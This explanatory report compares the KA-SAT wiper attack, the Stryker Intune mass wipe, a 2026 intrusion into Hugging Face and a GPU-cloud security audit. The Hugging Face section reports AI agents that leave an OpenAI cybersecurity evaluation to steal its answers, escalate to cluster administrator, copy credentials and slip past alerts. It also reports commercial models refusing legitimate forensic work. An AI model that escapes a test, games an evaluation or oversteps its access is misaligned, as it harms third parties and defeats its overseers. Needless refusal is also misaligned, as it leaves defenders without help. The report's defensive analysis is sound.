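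Reference works differ on the attack's military effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) says that the attack caused a loss in military communications at the start of the war. Kerttunen and colleagues judge that its military significance was limited. They add that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connectivity within two days, but the Zetter article they cite does not mention this. Ukraine also obtained Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after a minister asked Elon Musk for help.

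The attack seems most likely to have had a limited effect on the army, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from Zhora, and an official at war has reasons to play down an enemy's success. His account also does not rule out serious trouble in units that had no landline. If he is right about the army as a whole, it got through the outage largely because, like the grid operators, it had another way to communicate.

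### How governments attributed the attack to Russia

The United States was slow to publicly attribute the attack. In late March 2022 Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said "we have not yet attributed that attack" (The Record, *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack*). On 10 May the EU, the UK and the US blamed Russia.

The EU, UK and US statements did not link the attack to any particular part of the Russian state, while Estonia named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to The Record's *Western powers blame Russia for Ukraine satellite hack*. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022), ministers assessed that "the Russian military was behind this incident".

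In its press release, the UK government said Russia was "almost certain" to be responsible for the Viasat attack, but it named Russian military intelligence (the GRU) only in connection with other attacks on Ukraine that January. Kerttunen and colleagues nevertheless write that the UK blamed the GRU for the Viasat attack. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of the GRU's cyber operations includes the attack among examples of Russia's destructive activity, but not in its lists of attacks linked to each of three GRU units.

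One of the two main parts of the public evidence is the malware. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen found similarities between AcidRain and part of VPNFilter, an earlier program that infected routers, and had medium confidence that the two were related in their development. The FBI and later the NSA linked VPNFilter to different groups within the GRU. Shared code is a useful clue but weak proof, because programmers can reuse each other's work.

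The timing also suggests a link to Russia, because an unconnected attacker would be very unlikely to choose the night of the invasion. The EU and UK said the attack came about an hour before the invasion, whereas Kerttunen and colleagues put the first Russian missile strikes at 0200 UTC and the malicious traffic an hour later. Either sequence would fit a coordinated operation, since the intruder had entered the network the evening before.

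IOActive (2022), a security company, concluded that the GRU was almost certainly responsible and that its Unit 74455 (Sandworm) probably took part. But IOActive counted the governments' attributions as part of its evidence, so its conclusion does not independently confirm theirs. The British press release refers to "new UK and US intelligence", which neither government has published in detail. Outsiders have good reasons to suspect Russia but cannot check the evidence that presumably made the governments so sure. Russia routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations. Viasat said only that governments had identified "who they believe to be responsible".

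Kristina Walter, the NSA official who spoke alongside Colaluca in 2023, said her agency had spent months on the attribution to help other parts of the US government impose sanctions. She said the 10 May announcement "came with a second round of sanctions on Russia", which had put a financial burden on the country. She later confirmed that the sanctions issued that week were not explicitly tied to the Viasat attack, but said they resulted from the attribution.

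The link therefore depends largely on Walter's account. Blinken's statement announced no sanctions, and the EU said it was still "considering further steps". Western governments were already sanctioning Russia over the invasion itself, so it is hard to tell what the attribution added.

### What Viasat rebuilt

Colaluca said that by August 2023 Viasat had moved the service to new infrastructure, much of which it had built in the previous six months. Phil Mar told Via Satellite in 2025 that the company had replaced the entire ground segment. In his view, the most significant change was that Viasat had taken over running the network from its outside operator, which let it apply its own security measures directly.

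Mar said Viasat replaced the old ground segment because it was the weak area that "allowed the adversary to gain access to network". In its March 2022 report, Viasat had said there was no evidence that the attack had directly involved or compromised the "supporting satellite ground infrastructure". The company may have meant the gateways and their radio equipment rather than the management servers. Even so, this wording was too reassuring, because the same report described an intruder moving through the management network on the ground.

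Replacing everything also removes anything an intruder may have left behind, which a network's owner can rarely rule out. Viasat had inherited the equipment, and replacing it let the company build a system to its own design. The attack led to far more work than replacing the modems, even though the attackers had not damaged the satellite or, as far as anyone has reported, the ground equipment.

Colaluca thought that "a little bit more hygiene and a few extra things" could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack. Mar's first lesson was that companies often rehearse their response to an attack with a small technical team and leave out the other departments that a real incident would involve. This fits Colaluca's account of the days after the wipe, when answering customers and governments was a large part of the work.

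Colaluca said in 2023 that attacks on Viasat had continued since the rebuilding began, including several incidents involving the radio signals between the satellite and its ground stations, and that he expected the attackers to return. Mar argued in 2025 that better defences were probably pushing adversaries towards cruder methods such as jamming. He may be right, but armies also jam satellite signals for other reasons, so more jamming is not strong evidence that Viasat's network had become harder to enter.

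Mar gave his interview before a separate intrusion at Viasat became public. In June 2025 Bloomberg named the company as a victim of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-affiliated group that had collected tens of millions of phone records in a surveillance campaign against telecommunications companies (Insurance Journal, 2025). Viasat told Via Satellite (2025) that it had investigated "unauthorized access through a compromised device", had found no evidence of any impact on customers and believed it had dealt with the problem. Viasat has not said which device or network the intruders reached, so the incident is not evidence for or against the security of the rebuilt KA-SAT ground segment.

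## The 2026 wiping of Stryker's devices through its own management service

On 11 March 2026 an intruder erased tens of thousands of ordinary laptops and phones at Stryker, an American company that makes surgical equipment, implants and hospital beds. The intruder used a command that Stryker's own IT staff could have given. The KA-SAT attackers had broken into a specialised network and brought their own program to destroy the modems. The Stryker case shows that this kind of attack does not depend on satellites, unusual devices or custom malware.

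### Why companies can erase their own laptops

A *device management service* lets a company change settings on its laptops and phones over the internet, without calling them in. An employee enrols a device once, and it then regularly contacts the service for instructions, such as to install an update or require a longer passcode. Microsoft's service, Intune, gives administrators a single web console where they can monitor and control devices anywhere, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Intune is a control plane for office devices, much as KA-SAT's management servers were for modems.

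If a sales representative leaves a laptop full of hospital contracts on a train, an administrator can select it in the management console and order a wipe. The laptop erases itself the next time it goes online. Administrators use the same command when somebody leaves the company or a used phone goes to a new employee. The command has to work without the consent of the person holding the device, who may be a thief, so an honest employee can't refuse it either.

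The command can also reach devices that the company does not own. An unnamed Stryker employee told the Irish Examiner that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped", according to KrebsOnSecurity. Installing Outlook does not by itself let an employer erase a phone, but many companies make staff enrol their phones before they can read work email. Management services usually also offer a command that removes only the company's data, but if the employee was right, the intruder did not use it.

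### What Stryker confirmed and what others reported

Stryker (2026) disclosed the attack in a securities filing dated 11 March, which described "a global disruption to the Company's Microsoft environment" but did not explain the cause. Five days later, a letter signed by chief executive Kevin Lobo confirmed that the intruder had used Intune to carry out a wipe, and that laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers (simulated computers that share a physical machine with others) no longer worked (Stryker, 2026). The letter is the best evidence for the method, because Stryker had investigators inside its systems and little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation.

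The letter is less clear about the servers. Companies use Intune mainly for staff devices, so the intruder may have needed another tool to disable the servers. Stryker has not said whether the intruder used one.

The more detailed account comes from anonymous sources. On the day of the attack, a source told KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers appeared to have sent a remote wipe command to all connected devices. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, relayed a later report by BleepingComputer, another security news site. Its source said the intruder had compromised an administrator's account, created a new "Global Administrator" account and erased nearly 80,000 devices between 0500 and 0800 UTC. Stryker's letter supports the part about Intune but does not mention the accounts, the number of devices or the times.

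*Stryker taken down by Iran linked wiper attack*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia losing their devices in the middle of the night. The three-hour window ran from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. in Michigan, where Stryker has its headquarters, but it began in the afternoon in Australia. Either the summary is imprecise about local times or some of the devices were wiped outside the window.

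The weakest evidence comes from Handala, a self-described hacktivist group that used Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack. Handala said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, shut offices in 79 countries and taken 50 terabytes of data. It called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school on 28 February. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks links the group to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security.

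Handala's claim of responsibility is more believable than its numbers. *Cyberattack on Stryker Highlights Geopolitical Tensions and Security Risks* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) cites a report by James Rundle and Dustin Volz of The Wall Street Journal that employees' devices had displayed a logo linked to an Iran-affiliated group. Somebody with access to Stryker's systems must have put it there. But Handala said it had closed Stryker offices in 79 countries, while Stryker's website listed employees in only 61.

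McCann (2026) reported in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* that investigators had found no indication that any data had been stolen. McCann wrote this less than a week after the attack, when the investigation had barely begun, so the finding is a reason to doubt Handala's claim but doesn't disprove it.

### Hundreds of devices a minute

If the intruder erased 80,000 devices in three hours, the average rate was about 440 a minute. Handala's figure would mean at least 1,100 a minute over the same period.

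The lower count is much more plausible. Stryker had about 56,000 employees, so 80,000 devices is about 1.4 per employee, as one would expect if most people had a laptop and some also had an enrolled phone. Handala's count would be nearly 3.6 per employee. Servers could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Lobo mentions "40,000 laptops wiped" and also people's phones, but gives no number for the phones. His figure is compatible with 80,000 devices in total, but it confirms only half of them.

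The rate is close to the cautious estimate of 440 to 500 modems a minute for KA-SAT, but neither figure is exact enough for the similarity to mean much. Still, at 440 a minute, an administrator in Michigan who took ten minutes to wake up and log in would have lost another 4,400 devices.

### No wiper for a scanner to find

The KA-SAT attackers used a wiper, AcidRain, that researchers could later examine. Some early reports described wiper malware at Stryker too, according to Mishcon de Reya, but later evidence pointed to Intune's own erase command. The laptops and phones apparently ran their built-in erase function, so their security software had no destructive program to detect.

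Stryker first said that the attackers had used no malware, and repeated this in Lobo's letter of 16 March. It withdrew the statement a week later. According to Stryker's *Customer Update* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 23 March, investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other systems, and Stryker did not say that the file had erased anything.

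A scanner might therefore have detected the intruder earlier, on whichever system held the file, but it would have had nothing to detect once the wiping began. By then, the warning sign was the number of erase orders. Thousands in an hour are unusual, even if each is as valid in form as a routine order to erase a lost laptop.

### One stolen account was apparently enough

If BleepingComputer's source was right, the intruder added a new Global Administrator account during the attack. Global Administrator is the most powerful role in the Microsoft service that controls logins to a company's accounts. The stolen account may not have had permission to erase devices, or the intruder may have wanted a spare in case somebody disabled the stolen one. Either way, a company that counts only the accounts with permission to erase devices will miss the accounts that can grant that permission.

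None of this establishes that Stryker's administrators shared a credential. The stolen account may have belonged to one careful person. Stryker has not explained how the intruder got it, and said only that its investigation was continuing in its May quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Paganini notes that Handala is known for phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), and Palo Alto Networks has described the group's interest in breaking in through IT suppliers, but these habits are not evidence of what happened at Stryker.

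Fewer barriers probably stood between the entry point and the machines at Stryker than at KA-SAT. The KA-SAT intruder needed hours to get from the VPN to a server that could send software to modems. An Intune administrator can work from a browser, and the service already has a connection to every enrolled device, so an intruder with the right account can reach a company's laptops without first moving through its office networks.

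This makes the login the main barrier, along with any checks the company adds, such as approval by a second administrator. Stryker has not said which checks it had. No one has reported that any separation between countries or departments limited the damage, and the reports from four countries suggest that the intruder's reach was worldwide.

### The hospital products kept working

The separation between Stryker's office systems and its products seems to have held. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that the defibrillators and connected beds worked independently of the company's network, and that SurgiCount, which helps surgical teams track sponges, ran in its own cloud environment with no standard network path to the corporate one. It listed other products as running on Amazon's or Google's cloud, or on hospitals' own servers.

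A device is vulnerable to this kind of attack if it accepts commands from the management service, whatever operating system it runs. The intruder also wiped phones, which do not run Windows. Stryker therefore gave a weak explanation when it said that some of its Vocera communication products were not susceptible because they ran on Linux and did not rely on Windows. Its other explanation, that the systems for maintaining these products were isolated from the affected network, is much better.

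Another product, Vocera Ease, may have been less separate from Stryker's office systems than it looked. It ran on Amazon's cloud but used Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, to check logins. Stryker said that this component was unaffected but did not say whether the product used the same company directory as the office accounts. If it shared that directory, the intruder might have been able to use the new administrator account to lock users out without touching Amazon's servers.

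Nobody has said whether the intruder tried to reach Stryker's products. The same gap exists for KA-SAT, where the partition for airlines and governments survived. Stryker reported that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigation team, had found no evidence of access to customers' systems. That is reassuring, but the intruder may not have seriously tried to get through the barriers. The case for segmentation is perhaps a little stronger here than at KA-SAT, because a group seeking publicity would have had an obvious reason to disrupt hospital equipment if it could.

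LIFENET, Stryker's system for sending patient data from defibrillators to hospitals, was working normally, but the company heard that some hospitals and software suppliers might have paused their connections to it. Lobo later said that some hospitals had also kept Stryker's sales representatives out for a time, and that the company lost some urgent cases as a result. Technically sound separation did not fully protect the service, because customers could not check it for themselves.

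### Three weeks without production

An erased laptop is generally easier to restore than a wiped KA-SAT modem because the laptop can usually start up, connect to the internet and reinstall its software. Nobody has reported that Stryker had to replace large numbers of laptops.

Intune can set up laptops as well as erase them, but Stryker's staff could not safely use it to restore the wiped ones until they had removed the intruder. KrebsOnSecurity pointed to Reddit posts by people who said they were Stryker employees and had been told to uninstall Intune urgently. Uninstalling it would protect any device the intruder had not yet wiped, but it would also stop the company from managing that device in the usual way. Stryker has not described how it rebuilt the laptops or whether it restored the servers from backups.

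Stryker's business took weeks to recover. The company reportedly sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland on the first day. Lobo told investors in April that the company "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks". MassDevice, a trade publication, reported that electronic ordering and most manufacturing had returned by late March, and the factories were fully operational from the week of 1 April.

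Stryker's factories stopped, whereas Enercon's wind turbines had kept running without their KA-SAT connection. Stryker did not report damage to production machinery and has not explained why the factories stopped. A plausible reason is that factory staff can't tell what to make or where to send it without the ordering and planning systems.

The stoppage affected hospitals unevenly. Many already had Stryker's hip and knee implants in stock, so operations using them could go ahead. Hospitals could not stock implants made for a particular patient, and some operations planned for the week of 16 March had to be rescheduled because of shipping delays. A healthcare professional at a large American university medical system told KrebsOnSecurity on the first day that they could not order their usual surgical supplies.

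Stryker has not published a total cost. MedTech Dive reported that sales for the quarter grew by 2.6%, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025. It also reported that an analyst at RBC Capital Markets put the shortfall against forecasts at about $317 million. In its quarterly report, Stryker said that higher manufacturing and supply costs, mostly from idle production, had reduced its gross margin by two percentage points, or about $120 million on sales of $6.02 billion. The two figures measure different things, and neither includes the full cost of repairs.

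Much of the lost revenue was only delayed. In April, Stryker kept its sales forecast for the year, and sales excluding acquisitions and currency effects grew by 9% in the second quarter. But on that quarter's earnings call, Stryker (2026) was still planning for the IT costs of the clean-up and expected to spend the second half of the year catching up on hospital beds and other large equipment. In September, Investing.com's *Stryker at Wells Fargo healthcare conference* attributed a continuing shortage of products for treating blood vessels to the attack, and put the effect on the company's third-quarter growth at 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Lobo had called the same shortage an unexpected supply problem on the second-quarter call and had not blamed the attack, so the attack's link to the shortage is less certain than its link to the three weeks of lost production.

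## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and its shared cluster credential

Hugging Face runs a website where people share and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own actions) broke into the servers that process uploaded datasets and, from there, gained administrator rights over Kubernetes clusters behind the service. The agents had left the test environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, which they had guessed the company might host.

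The Hugging Face intrusion is much better documented than those at Viasat and Stryker, neither of which has explained whose credentials its intruder used. Hugging Face first made the intrusion public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), then published a detailed timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). OpenAI later published its own technical report. The two companies agree on most of the route the agents took, but not on how much the agents controlled at the end of it.

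Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 0228 UTC on 9 July to 1414 UTC on 13 July, according to the company's summary, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The total includes work the agents did elsewhere before they got into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the report by the IT company noze, gives a count for each day. The agents took 4,914 actions in the first two days, while they set up their tools and looked around, and another 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, when they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

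### Strangers' files on production machines

When somebody uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it so that the website can, for example, show visitors the first few rows. The programs that do this, called *workers*, ran in the company's production clusters. Their software had two flaws. One let a specially made dataset extract files from the worker's machine, and the other let a dataset run its author's code there. OpenAI reports that the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

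The KA-SAT and Stryker intruders apparently came in through staff logins, which a company can try to restrict to a few people and devices. Hugging Face can't restrict uploads in that way, because its business is accepting files from strangers. The agents used stolen user accounts, after finding 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, but needing an account was hardly a barrier, since anyone can sign up for one and upload a dataset.

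GPU cloud providers are even more exposed, since their customers pay to run their own code. A company in either business should expect an intruder to take over a worker sooner or later, and the damage will depend on what that worker can reach.

### Credentials that the workers could read

The settings of Hugging Face's workers contained passwords and access tokens for other internal services, so an intruder who could read a worker's files could read those too. A worker could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine it ran on.

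The agents found a signing key among the cluster's secrets, according to noze. A stolen token works only until it expires or somebody revokes it, but whoever holds the signing key can keep making new tokens that any service trusting the key will accept. The agents therefore no longer needed to steal a login for each of those services. Revoking the tokens one at a time would not have helped, because the agents could make more until somebody replaced the signing key.

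The agents also took a key to the company's VPN and credentials for several cloud accounts, its code repositories and its staff messaging system. They used the VPN key to enrol an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. By noze's count, this put 181 enrolled devices within reach, though network access alone does not give control of a device. Hugging Face had relied partly on that network to keep outsiders away from its code. The VPN key let the agents get around this protection, and they downloaded four private repositories.

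Tailscale, which makes the VPN software, has since said that several of its features could have reduced the risk. One is workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity each time it connects instead of using a stored key. The company has an interest in promoting its features, but its list also includes "safer defaults", which reads partly as an admission about its product.

### No rule against over-privileged programs

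Kubernetes normally runs each program in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. A container can be given *privileged* status, which removes most of that isolation and can give the program root access to the whole machine. Some of a cluster's own software, such as storage drivers, needs this access, but a program that previews datasets does not.

Before Kubernetes starts a program, it can check the program against *admission rules* set by the operator. A common rule rejects any program that requests privileged status without an exemption. According to noze, the agents started a privileged program on a production machine at 1953 UTC on 11 July and obtained root access. They then spread to eleven machines. Hugging Face probably already had some admission rules, since it later described its new ones as "stricter", but none blocked this program.

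OpenAI says the agents got root access on a production machine in a different way, by entering a program that already had privileged status. The agents may have used both methods, since they were trying many at once. An admission rule would have stopped the first method but not the one OpenAI describes, because Kubernetes had already accepted the program.

An admission rule would have helped most early in the evening, because an administrator can usually change or remove such rules and the agents gained administrator rights less than three hours later. The rule might not have stopped them from gaining those rights, however. According to OpenAI, they got the decisive credential through the account of an ordinary compromised worker, which would mean they did not need a privileged program to reach it.

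### One connector for several clusters

Engineers who manage dozens of clusters do not want a separate login for each one. Hugging Face used an access management tool that reached the clusters through a *connector*, a piece of software with its own credential. Several clusters shared one connector. Because of a setup error, the connector's account also belonged to a built-in Kubernetes group whose members have full administrator rights.

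The agents used the connector's credential at 2243 UTC on 11 July. According to noze, the credential gave them administrator rights on several internal clusters.

Hugging Face's connector credential worked on several clusters and carried unlimited rights, which seem to have been granted by accident without anybody noticing. Either mistake alone would have done less harm. If each cluster had had its own credential, a thief who stole one would have controlled only that cluster. A shared credential with only the rights that the connector needed would have let the thief reach several clusters but do much less in each.

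The credential also belonged to software rather than a person. A company can make an engineer confirm each login on a phone, but a connector has to log in unattended at any hour, so anyone with a copy of its credential can log in without that confirmation.

OpenAI gives a narrower account of what the agents gained. It says that the connector's credential let them list about 54 Kubernetes destinations, and that they obtained "administrator-equivalent" access to one cluster and created a privileged program in another. It describes the access to the first cluster as "read-only inventory access", which is odd because an administrator can normally change things. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI says the agents had "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters".

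The two accounts may differ because Hugging Face describes what the credential allowed, while OpenAI describes what its agents did with it. Hugging Face's account is the better guide to how bad the weakness was, because the company can inspect the connector's settings and has little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. OpenAI, which has the records of its agents' activity, may still be right that they used only part of the access.

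OpenAI had similar weaknesses in its own research environment. Many research jobs shared one credential for the service that supplied software packages. Agents used it to gain administrator rights over that service, and in early July OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new jobs. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model gained full administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI and created a privileged program. OpenAI says that the activity against its own infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI is still a second AI company where a shared credential led to administrator rights, and it trains frontier models.

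### Thirteen hours and thousands of failures

OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents were no faster in elapsed time than the KA-SAT intruder, who took about eleven hours from the first failed login to the mass loss of modems.

The comparison is rough because the two timings start at different stages of the intrusions. The KA-SAT intruder may also have studied the network for months beforehand, while nothing suggests that the agents already knew the layout of Hugging Face's internal systems. An AI-led intrusion can go faster. In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded one that went from a public notebook server to stolen database contents in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. That intrusion took a shorter route, probably through a smaller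 system.

The Hugging Face intrusion stands out for its number of attempts. On 11 July, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds over the whole day. Most of the campaign's actions failed, according to Forlini's Fortune article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). A human intruder who had failed that often might have given up or stopped to rest.

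Hugging Face called the individual weaknesses "familiar" and said that a capable human attacker could have exploited them, according to extracts collected by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. The company listed unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud credentials, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. An operator can leave weaknesses like these unfixed for years if attackers rarely have the patience to try every combination, but the agents tried a great many combinations in a weekend.

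### Alerts that nobody joined together

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts about the agents, but the company did not take them seriously enough, and nobody analyzed them together while the intrusion was spreading.

Three events on the Saturday evening show why this is hard. A program obtained privileged status at 1953 UTC, a machine joined the private network at 2123, and the connector's credential came into use at 2243. Each could be an engineer doing ordinary work, but the three together would have been alarming if traced to machines that had just been processing strangers' datasets. To see the connection, somebody would have had to compare records from the cluster, the VPN and the access tool, which are separate systems.

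The agents failed thousands of times. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face said that the failed attempts made so much noise that they concealed the one route that worked. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, explains that the early probes looked like low-confidence events, each too minor to trigger a response. A system that scores each event separately can miss such probes however many there are.

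In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had caught the intrusion by correlating signals with the help of a language model. This is consistent with the later account if the correlation worked but came too late. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, which probably made matters worse. As one of its fixes, the company made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

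OpenAI also had an early warning on 27 June, when one of its monitoring tools flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to agents in the cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The last recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The programs that the agents had planted received instructions and returned results over the public internet. Without that connection, the agents could no longer use them, whatever rights the programs still had inside the clusters.

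Cutting the connection did not retrieve the credentials the agents had already copied. A week later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. This helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days earlier without knowing which model was behind it.

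Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the intrusion. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The team first gave the attack records to commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and said this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

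### What the agents read and changed

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the evaluation's challenges and solutions. The agents also read records of search queries to the dataset service. They read that service's internal database but did not write to it, and noze says network records rule out bulk extraction. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small web applications that users host on the site), and its published software matched the expected versions.

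The claim that "no user data was taken", which Lee attributes to Hugging Face, is too strong. OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and that agents copied some private data into public datasets. This was users' private data, though much of it concerned the evaluation and so may belong to the five datasets Hugging Face listed.

Accounts of what happened to the source code also conflict. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI says that the agents modified a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change its code, which set off an automated test run. The proposal was not merged or released, and the branch no longer exists. The safest reading is that the agents briefly changed the code, but none of their changes reached the software that customers use.

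Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if a company released no altered software, an intruder may still have had permission to alter it. That permission is worrying in itself at a company that distributes models to other AI developers. An intruder who wanted to spread tampered software would have valued the permission more than the evaluation's answers.

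### Rebuilding from clean copies

Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset software and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened its admission rules and, according to noze, blocked programs throughout the cluster from obtaining the cloud credentials of the machines they run on.

The team rebuilt many more machines than those where the agents had obtained root access. Lee says the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it could not distinguish leftover code from the evaluation from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, also recommends replacing credentials in bulk and rebuilding machines instead of repairing them.

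This was expensive but sensible, because investigators can spend weeks trying to prove that a server is clean. A cloud operator can also replace one remotely, which Viasat could not do for most of its wiped modems.

The repairs listed in the July disclosure do not include a redesign of the connector. Replacing its credential locks out anyone holding the old one, but if several clusters share the new one, its theft would expose them all again. Hugging Face may have separated the clusters or reduced the connector's rights without saying so in the disclosure.

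### The shared credential that KA-SAT lacked

Hugging Face's shared credential is documented, as is the error that made it so powerful. The public evidence does not establish whether KA-SAT administrators also shared a credential. Both systems were clearly poorly segmented. The KA-SAT intruder moved from a VPN to the modem servers in an evening, and the agents at Hugging Face moved from a dataset preview to administering clusters in half a day.

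The outcomes differed greatly because the agents wiped nothing. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on the report, told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud service as a "dry run", which simulates an action without carrying it out. Carreira took this as a sign that the agents were not trying to "break things", but his evidence covers only requests to the cloud service. In the clusters, the agents did start programs and change systems.

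The agents' restraint is little evidence of how well Hugging Face's controls would have stopped a wipe. A Kubernetes administrator can delete every program on a cluster, so an intruder with the KA-SAT attackers' aims could have caused a large outage with the same credential. More than 39 hours passed between the first use of the connector's credential and the agents' last recorded action, whereas most of the KA-SAT modems that failed in the mass outage did so within 45 minutes.

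## What a 2026 audit of 25 GPU cloud providers found

Hugging Face is one company, and its weaknesses may not be typical. SemiAnalysis, the research company behind Patel and Nishball's guide, tests GPU cloud providers and rates them for customers. Its tests provide the broadest public evidence on rented AI clusters. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the security flaws SemiAnalysis found while preparing its latest ratings. At one provider, the testers showed that a customer could run programs on another customer's machines. At other providers, they mostly saw information they should not have been able to see.

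### A search for old flaws from a customer's account

Between April and July 2026, the testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers. They logged in as ordinary customers and checked whether the software was up to date and whether they could see or reach anything belonging to other tenants. Customers can't see some things that matter, such as how a provider installs operating systems or updates firmware, so the testers also interviewed providers and their customers.

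The audit covered only configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. A provider could therefore have passed by installing updates and following the manuals. A clean result would be little evidence that a cluster could withstand an intruder who knew of an unpublished flaw.

Nanos and colleagues say they told every provider what they had found and allowed 90 days for repairs. Before each deadline, the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis also told that provider's customers and investors about the flaws.

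### A monitoring key that could read every customer's records

One provider kept all its customers' monitoring records in a single Prometheus system and separated them only in the Grafana charts that each customer saw. The testers had rented four servers, but their charts also showed a fifth that belonged to someone else.

After the provider corrected the charts, the testers found that their dashboard fetched its data with a key that gave read access to every customer's records, and that they could use this key to query Prometheus directly. The records came from banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the testers were working. SemiAnalysis says the provider fixed the problem within a week of hearing about it.

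The customers all shared one credential for the monitoring system. Giving each customer a credential that worked only for its own records would have been safer.

The monitoring key gave read-only access to records. These showed how busy each customer's chips were, the names of projects and programs, how many requests AI models were answering, and the state of firewalls and switches. This information would help an intruder choose a target. The records also listed web consoles for administering other customers' servers, which may have had a known flaw. The testers did not check because they had no server of that kind, so nobody has shown that the key could have led to control of a machine.

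### Partition keys and 532 visible endpoints

Large clusters often connect their chips with a type of fast network called InfiniBand. Servers rented by different customers may share this network, so the provider divides it into partitions and gives each one a number called a *partition key*. Two servers can exchange traffic only if they belong to the same partition.

Nvidia's security guidelines describe InfiniBand keys as access tokens. A partition key is therefore more like a membership number than a password, and it doesn't encrypt anything. The network enforces the membership, according to Nvidia's partitioning documentation, and a customer can't escape a partition by changing settings on its own server. But the customer depends on the provider to assign the partitions correctly.

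The mistakes the testers found involved the default partition, which contains every server on the network. If a provider gives a customer a private partition but also leaves the customer's servers in the default one, those servers are not isolated from any others on the network.

At one provider, the default partition was still active, and a standard diagnostic tool listed 532 host names and endpoints, including other customers'. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the partition. At another provider, they could see 80 machines through the default partition, but a basic connection test between their own four servers failed. A customer would soon complain about servers that can't communicate, but the leak at the first provider could have gone unnoticed for much longer because it didn't interfere with anyone's work.

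Both cases show weak segmentation, and in both the testers obtained only information. The provider with the 80 visible machines had also not set the separate management key that stops an ordinary server from changing network equipment settings. An intruder might have used that gap to interfere with the network itself, but the testers did not report trying.

The finding of 532 endpoints appears to predate the rest of the audit. SemiAnalysis had already published a sentence about visible endpoints at one provider, and in April 2026 that provider's marketing team asked twice for it to be removed or reworded. The team said that the phrase could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the test date from December to November 2025. If this was the provider with the 532 endpoints, it had fixed the fault months before the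 main round of testing began. The mistake has persisted since at least 2024, when Patel and Nishball described misconfigured partition keys.

### One root key for every server in a cluster

On the cluster with 80 visible machines, the provider confirmed that its own key could log in to every server as root without a password. This permanent, shared key is more dangerous than the monitoring key because a thief who copied it from one engineer's laptop would control the whole cluster. A provider needs some way to repair its servers, but it could use a different key for each server or issue keys that expire when the repair is done.

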